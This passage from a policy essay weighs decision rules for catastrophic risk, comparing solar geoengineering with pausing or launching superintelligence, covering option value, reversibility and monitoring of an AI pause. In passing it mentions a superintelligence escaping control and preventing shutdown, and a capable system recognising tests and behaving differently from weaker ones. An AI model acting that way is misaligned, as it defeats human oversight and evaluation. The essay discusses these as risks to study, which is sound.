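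The method works well for weighing a rare disaster against an ordinary cost, but it adds little to a choice between two rare disasters. When the chance of a disaster is 1% or less, *p*^2.5 multiplies its weight by about 2.5, whichever option it belongs to. In the example of A and B, both expected losses would grow by about that factor, and the advice would still reverse near 8 million units. Without a cap, both expected losses would still be infinite.

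Buchak's argument for caution also fits climate change better than AI. People born after drastic warming could complain that earlier generations had gambled with their lives, but nobody would be born after extinction to make that complaint. Buchak leaves open how to decide when a policy could be wonderful for people alive now and terrible for later ones, as an early launch of superintelligence could be on Bostrom's assumptions. She also leaves open what a group should do when its members disagree about the probabilities.

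### Possibilities that cancel and possibilities that do not

The difficulty with two infinite losses also arises in Pascal's wager. In the seventeenth century, Blaise Pascal argued that people should believe in God because even a small chance of an infinite reward outweighs any finite cost. The many-gods reply is that there might equally be a god who rewards unbelievers, or one who punishes Christians. These possibilities also have infinite stakes, so Pascal's argument supports incompatible beliefs.

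A precautionary argument that relies only on the size of a catastrophe has the same weakness. If the bare possibility that AI will kill everyone is enough to require stopping it, the bare possibility that only AI could save everyone from another threat is enough to require building it. Phillips-Robins gives the example of particle accelerators. Some scientists suggested there was a tiny chance that one could create a strangelet, a form of matter that would destroy the Earth. If large enough stakes were sufficient, that suggestion alone would have justified a ban. He thinks people should become more sceptical as the claimed stakes rise. In some models of how to revise beliefs, a claim's probability falls so quickly as its stakes grow that claims with larger stakes deserve less weight.

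But the many-gods reply does not show that opposite possibilities always cancel. A defender of Pascal can answer that one god is more probable than the others, and that people should choose the option with the best chance of the infinite reward. That answer helps only if there is evidence about which god is more probable. In climate and AI policy, there is at least some evidence about the opposing dangers, and it is often better for one than for the other.

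In *Cluelessness* (2016), the philosopher Hilary Greaves distinguishes two situations in which people cannot tell whether an act will do more good than harm in the long run. In the first, simple cluelessness, the unknown effects are symmetrical. For example, helping somebody across a road slightly delays traffic, which changes who meets whom and which children are born. The delay might eventually lead to a tyrant's birth, but it is just as likely to prevent one. These possibilities cancel out, so people can ignore them.

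In complex cluelessness, people have specific reasons to expect both good and bad effects from a choice, but do not know how to weigh them. Refusing geoengineering might make governments cut emissions faster, or might leave the world unprotected if they don't. Pausing AI might give safety researchers time, or might build up an overhang that leaves them with less time later. Being unable to measure these reasons does not justify ignoring them or assuming that they cancel out exactly.

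Many of the dangers here fall into neither situation, because the evidence is stronger for one danger than for the other, and it is fairly clear which. In eleven climate models, temperatures rise quickly after a large spraying programme stops, while the idea that spraying might set off an unknown ecological collapse has no comparable support. The collapse would be worse, but the sudden stop deserves more weight in deciding how much to spray.

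Weitzman worried less about genetically modified crops than about warming, because countless mutations have already occurred in nature and wild plants have survived them, whereas greenhouse gases may never have entered the air this fast before. He admitted that this might be little more than intuition. Comparing risks this way is also less useful for AI, because nobody has experience of either superintelligence or a worldwide halt to AI development lasting decades.

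### What each rule needs to know

The table shows how far each rule gets when both options could end in catastrophe.

| Rule | What people need to know | What it recommends |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest average loss, with no limit on losses | The whole of both tails | Nothing, if both averages are infinite |
| Lower chance of every size of loss | Which tail is thinner at each point | A clear choice, unless the tails cross |
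| Lowest average loss, with bounded utility | Probabilities, and how bad the worst outcome is | A choice that may change with the bound |
| Maximin | The worst outcome of each option | Nothing, if both are extinction |
| Gardiner's conditions | Whether caution has a tolerable worst case and costs little that matters | Nothing, unless the cautious option is safe |
| Sunstein's test | Roughly how good and bad the outcomes are | Caution, if its worst case is much milder and its cost modest |
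| Steel's consistency | Whether the evidence for each danger meets the same standard | Acceptable options, perhaps several or none |
| Buchak's weighting | Probabilities, and how much caution is reasonable | A choice, provided losses have a limit |

If the worst outcome of both options is extinction, only information about likelihood can give a reason to prefer one. A rough range of probabilities may be enough, or good evidence for one danger and none for the other. But someone who insists that nothing is known about the chances cannot also claim that the worst case favours halting AI or launching it early.

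These rules are easier to apply to climate policy, because its options differ more in how bad their worst outcomes are. Moderate emissions cuts pass Steel's test and come close to meeting Gardiner's conditions. A small spraying programme alongside steep cuts has a much milder worst case than a large one without them, so even maximin selects the small programme if it can be reliably kept small. Neither result requires a probability for runaway warming, which is an advantage because Weitzman and Nordhaus disagreed about whether to assign one.

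## Reversibility, learning and measures that reduce both risks

People who cannot tell which of two dangers is more likely may still know which choice they could reverse. If better evidence is coming, that is a reason to start with the reversible choice and decide again later. Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open "option value". Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher derived it in 1974 for land that could not be restored once developed, and Claude Henry published a similar result the same year.

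### What keeping a choice open is worth

*What's the Option?* (Traeger, 2013) gives a two-period example of an irreversible project that costs 1 unit and is equally likely to bring benefits worth 4 units or nothing. The average benefit is 2 units, so going ahead now is worth 1 unit on average, and an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would approve it.

If people will know the benefit by next year, they can wait and go ahead only if it is 4. They then have an even chance of gaining 3, or 1.5 on average. Let β be the value today of one unit received next year. Waiting is worth 1.5 × β today, so it is better than going ahead now if β is more than two thirds.

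One unit of that 1.5 is the project's average gain without any learning, which waiting only postpones by a year. The other half unit comes from learning, because people have an even chance of saving the cost of a useless project. Economists call this half unit the quasi-option value.

Real evidence is seldom perfect, so the table extends Traeger's example to evidence that is sometimes wrong, with β set to 0.9. Going ahead now is still worth 1.

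| How often the evidence is right | Value of waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.90 | Go ahead now |
| 80% | 0.99 | Go ahead now, barely |
| 90% | 1.17 | Wait |
| 100% | 1.35 | Wait |

If the evidence is right 75% of the time, the project still has a one in four chance of gaining 4 units when the evidence is unfavorable. That chance is worth an average of 1 unit, exactly what the project costs. People therefore do no worse on average by going ahead whatever the evidence shows, so the evidence is worth nothing to them.

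Waiting can also be dangerous. Suppose the evidence is perfect and β is 1, but waiting a year risks a disaster that going ahead at once would have prevented. If the disaster would cause a loss of 8.5 units and rule out the project, waiting is worth 1.5 − 10*h*, where *h* is the chance of the disaster. Waiting is then better than going ahead at once only if *h* is below 5%, and a worse disaster would lower that limit.

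The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, part of a guide to cost-benefit analysis, uses the example of a forest that people could clear or preserve. If they might learn something that would make clearing it worthwhile, waiting is better than promising to preserve it forever, because they can still preserve it later. By the same reasoning, a moratorium on geoengineering or AI that governments review every few years is better than a permanent ban.

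This argument assumes that future decision-makers will choose well. A campaigner who expects governments to start spraying in a false emergency, or to launch AI under pressure from rivals, may want to remove that option. A permanent ban would also signal more strongly than a renewable one that emissions must fall. These are reasonable arguments for permanence, but they depend on predictions about politics, and their proponents need to show that a renewable ban would fail.

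Few studies have measured how much option value matters in practice. The OECD cites a study of forests in Costa Rica in which uncertainty about the forests' value justified preserving more of them. But this uncertainty mattered considerably less than ordinary questions, such as how to count the forests' benefits to the rest of the world. Option value is therefore unlikely to justify a precaution that looks poor on every other ground.

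### When neither choice is easy to undo

Arrow, Fisher and Henry used option value to argue for preserving nature. Investors use almost the same mathematics to decide when to delay spending, since a company cannot recover what it spends on a factory nobody needs. In climate policy the two uses conflict. Warming is hard to reverse, which favours acting early, but spending on new power plants is also hard to reverse, which favours waiting. Sunstein made the general point in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* that both acting and waiting can be irreversible, so a rule against irreversible steps can forbid either.

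| Choice | What people could take back | What they could not |
|---|---|---|
| Keep emitting | Plans to burn more fuel later | Carbon dioxide that stays in the air for centuries |
| Cut emissions | The cuts, since the fuel is still in the ground | Money spent on replacing plants early |
| Start spraying aerosols | The particles, within a few years | Harm from a sudden stop, once they mask a lot of warming |
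| Ban aerosols | The law | Ice and species lost before a system is ready |
| Launch superintelligence | Perhaps nothing | Extinction, or permanent rule by whoever controls it |
| Ban superintelligence | The law, if governments can agree to repeal it | Deaths the technology would have prevented |

Both acting and waiting can cause irreversible losses, but these differ greatly in size and need to be compared. Replacing a coal plant early wastes money, which a country can earn again, while the carbon dioxide from keeping it running will warm the planet for centuries. For most emissions cuts, option value therefore favours acting early.

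Spraying is easy to reverse in its first year, but once it masks a degree of warming, operators can stop safely only by winding it down over decades. A government that starts spraying because it believes it can stop at any time needs to know when stopping quickly will no longer be safe.

AI deployments also vary in how reversible they are. A company can switch off a model that runs only on its own computers, but it cannot recall one that people have downloaded. A superintelligence that escaped human control might prevent anyone from switching it off. Delay usually leaves the choice open for humanity, but not for the people who die in the meantime. Option value is therefore a stronger reason to delay if the aim is to avoid extinction than if it is to save as many people now alive as possible. A ban that can be repealed only with the consent of rival powers also leaves the choice less open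 than one with an expiry date.

### Whether the evidence arrives in time

Evidence about a danger is useful only if people can gather it and respond before the danger arrives. The OECD points out that people gain nothing by waiting if they cannot resolve their ignorance at all. Waiting can still help when nobody knows the probabilities, provided they become clearer in the meantime.

Research on aerosol systems keeps the option usable, even for people who hope never to use it. Suppose scientists establish in 2045 that the climate is very sensitive to carbon dioxide. Waxman, Spector and colleagues (2026), in *A proposal for the safety and controllability requirements*, think an aerosol system could be in use within a decade. If governments had banned its development, they could not start using one until about 2055, and by then the planet would have warmed by another quarter of a degree at the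 recent rate. If they had a tested system, they could start within a year or two.

For AI, the same calculation can make it pointless for one company to wait if its rivals don't. If a company is six months ahead and needs two years to find out whether its system is safe, a rival will probably launch a similar system before the research is finished. An agreement among the companies to wait would give the research time to finish.

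Some evidence comes only from using a technology. Waxman and colleagues, who work for the startup Stardust, argue that laboratory work and small outdoor trials can settle most questions about whether the particles are toxic or damage ozone. But such trials cannot show how a worldwide programme would affect the climate. Model projections of regional rainfall are uncertain, and natural variation could hide a small programme's effects for years or decades.

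They would therefore increase the spraying in stages. In the smallest stage, operators would measure the particles and calculate how much sunlight they reflect. Operators would measure the change in the Earth's energy balance directly only in an intermediate stage, when it reached about 0.3 watts per square metre. That is about twice the usual estimates for the effect of the change in ship fuel. It is also about a tenth of what would cancel all the warming since pre-industrial times, so it would eventually mask roughly 0.14°C.

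That is slightly above the 0.1°C at which Parker and Irvine think a sudden stop could start to matter. Operators would therefore reach the limit of what they could safely reverse at about the time they could first measure their effect on the planet's energy balance, and long before they could be sure of the effect on monsoons. They could hold the programme at that level for many years, but a government that had begun spraying because of severe warming might not be willing to wait.

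Developers face a similar problem with AI. They can learn a lot from releasing weaker systems gradually and withdrawing those that misbehave. But a weak system's behaviour may not predict how a system that can recognise a test will behave.

### Measures that lower both risks

Felgenhauer and colleagues recommend looking for what Graham and Wiener called risk-superior moves, which reduce both the target risk and the countervailing risk. For example, when airbags killed children, the solution was to redesign the airbags and have children sit in the back.

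When manufacturers replaced chlorofluorocarbons, which damaged the ozone layer, they switched to substitutes that spared it but turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases. Governments are now phasing those out too. Anyone proposing a risk-superior move, meaning one that reduces both risks, should therefore check whether it increases a third. That search has to stop at some point, however, because the original danger may get worse while the analysis continues.

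Steeper emissions cuts reduce both the danger from warming and the amount of warming that aerosols would have to mask. If cuts lowered the masked warming from 1.5°C to 1°C, the permanent loss of productivity after a sudden stop to spraying would fall from about 13% to 5% by Hartzmark and Shue's formula. Unlike spraying, cuts also slow ocean acidification.

Cutting emissions is the strongest candidate in climate policy for reducing both risks because it helps whether or not anyone ever sprays aerosols to cool the planet. The main cost is replacing the world's energy system, and the benefits take decades to build up. Closing coal plants also removes pollution that masks some warming, so that warming appears before the benefit of lower emissions arrives. Badly designed cuts could raise heating costs for poor households, as Japan's nuclear closures did. Neither of these side effects comes close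 to a global catastrophe.

Capping aerosol cooling reduces the damage from a sudden stop but leaves more warming in place than a larger programme would. It can reduce both dangers only if governments also cut emissions, so that the climate needs less cooling as they phase the programme down.

A cap also makes it easier to end the programme safely. Waxman and colleagues would require a system that operators can phase down over years to a decade. If the programme were masking 1°C, removing it over ten years would add 0.1°C of warming a year, four times the recent rate. Parker and Irvine's slower schedule would add 0.2°C per decade, so a programme that had to end within ten years could mask no more than 0.2°C. A larger programme would need a longer phase-down, and governments would have to keep agreeing on and paying for it throughout.

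The third risk is that nobody keeps to the cap. A government that approved spraying because the cap was low might raise it after a bad summer. An expiry date would not prevent this unless emissions had fallen enough for people to accept the warming that would follow when the spraying ended.

Spare aircraft and factories make a long interruption in delivery less likely, but how much less depends on what causes interruptions. Suppose a single system has a 1% chance each year of stopping for too long. If a second, identical system failed independently, the yearly chance of both failing would be 0.01%. But if half of the original 1% risk came from events that would disable both systems, such as a nuclear war or a severe solar storm, the yearly chance would still be about 0.5%, so the spare would only halve the risk.

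Governments may also rely more on a safer system. Suppose they responded to the spare system by increasing the masked warming from 1°C to 1.5°C. By Hartzmark and Shue's formula, the expected loss from a sudden stop would rise from 0.049% of output a year to 0.064%, even though a stop had become half as likely. The larger programme might still be worthwhile because the extra cooling would prevent some ordinary climate damage, but the spare system would no longer have reduced the risk it was built for. Spare capacity therefore works best with a cap on cooling.

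Waxman and colleagues propose safety requirements that any aerosol system should meet before governments use it. They present these as a first proposal and leave the final rules to governments.

- The particles should be made of compounds already known to be safe, with human exposure at ground level typically 100 to 1,000 times below the highest dose that caused no harm in tests.
- The programme should change the ozone layer by no more than about 0.3% on average over most of the world.
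- It should heat the lower stratosphere over the tropics by no more than 1.5°C, about as much as the eruption of Pinatubo did.
- Operators should be able to predict the reflected sunlight to within 10%, adjust it within a month and keep the two hemispheres in balance.
- If spraying stops, most of the cooling effect should disappear within about a year and nearly all of it within five.

A system that met these rules could protect people from warming with less risk from the spraying itself. Meeting them would take years of testing, and probably new kinds of particle in place of sulphur. Waxman and colleagues also suggest tagging particles so that anyone who sampled them could tell where and when they entered the air. Governments could use the tags to check who had been spraying, which might prevent some disputes.

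Requiring a quick shutdown involves a trade-off. If the particles had an unexpected side effect, people would want them gone within a year. But if an accident stopped the spraying, particles that disappear quickly would also let the warming return quickly. Particles that lasted ten years would make a sudden stop much gentler, but mistakes would be much harder to correct. The proposal prioritises correcting mistakes, yet it does not require spare aircraft or factories to guard against accidental stops.

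It would also be hard to enforce. Waxman and colleagues acknowledge that the ozone limit is somewhat below what current measurements can detect. They leave for later the questions of how confident anyone should be that a system meets the rules and who should decide how much to cool the planet.

A technical standard could make deployment more tempting by giving governments the impression that experts had approved it. The company that wrote this standard also hopes to supply the system. It writes in its paper that solar geoengineering may be the only way to limit warming in the coming decades, which could weaken public support for emissions cuts. An independent standard that included a cap and a plan for emissions would carry less of this risk.

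AI safety research that makes superintelligence safer also reduces the harm from delay, because people need not wait as long to launch it. In the standard example with an extinction hazard of 0.1% a year, research that cut the transition risk by 20% a year instead of 10% would shorten the best wait from 39 years to 23. The risk at launch would fall from about 1% to 0.5%, and humanity's chance of surviving both the wait and the launch would rise from 95% to 97%. People now alive would also benefit, because fewer of them would die before the launch.

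Safety research needs skilled staff and computing power that companies could otherwise use to improve their products, a small sacrifice compared with the lives at stake. But some of this research also helps companies build more capable systems, since a model that follows instructions reliably is easier to sell and to use for further research. In the standard example, launching a year earlier adds nearly five percentage points to the transition risk, so a safety method that lowered the risk by four points but brought the launch forward by a year would do more harm than good.

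Safety research can also make people too confident. If a new method leads a company to believe that a 20% risk is only 5%, the company may launch a system it would otherwise have held back. Independent checks and research into how the methods fail reduce this danger. Such work is also less likely to speed up AI development than work that makes models more useful.

Governments could prepare to verify a pause in AI development without agreeing to one. They could register large groups of chips, test ways to monitor them, and let American and Chinese inspectors practise at a few sites. If a pause later became urgent, they could then start it sooner. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues gives countries 120 days to register their chips. The United States may have a lead of only about six months, so registration alone could use up most of the time a pause was meant to gain.

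Better inspection would also make a halt less likely to cause a war. In the earlier example of a rival suspected of running a secret project, only a third of the alarms were real. If inspectors could cut the false alarm rate from 10% to 1%, more than four fifths of the alarms would be real. A government could then respond to an alarm with less fear of attacking a rival that had no secret project, and a rival that expected to be caught would have less reason to cheat.

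The equipment and inspectors would cost money, and companies would worry about their trade secrets. An enemy could also use a register of data centres to choose targets, and a government could turn the monitoring against its own citizens. Inspectors can reduce these risks by measuring only what they need, such as a site's power use, and by leaving small computers alone.

Being able to pause AI development could also lead governments to pause too readily or for too long, just as a tested aerosol system could lead them to spray too readily. But they would still have to decide to pause, and a monitoring system that let everyone confirm a pause could also let them confirm that it was ending in stages, which would reduce the danger from an overhang. Even companies that paused on their own would benefit, because their rivals could confirm that they had stopped before deciding whether to do the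 same.
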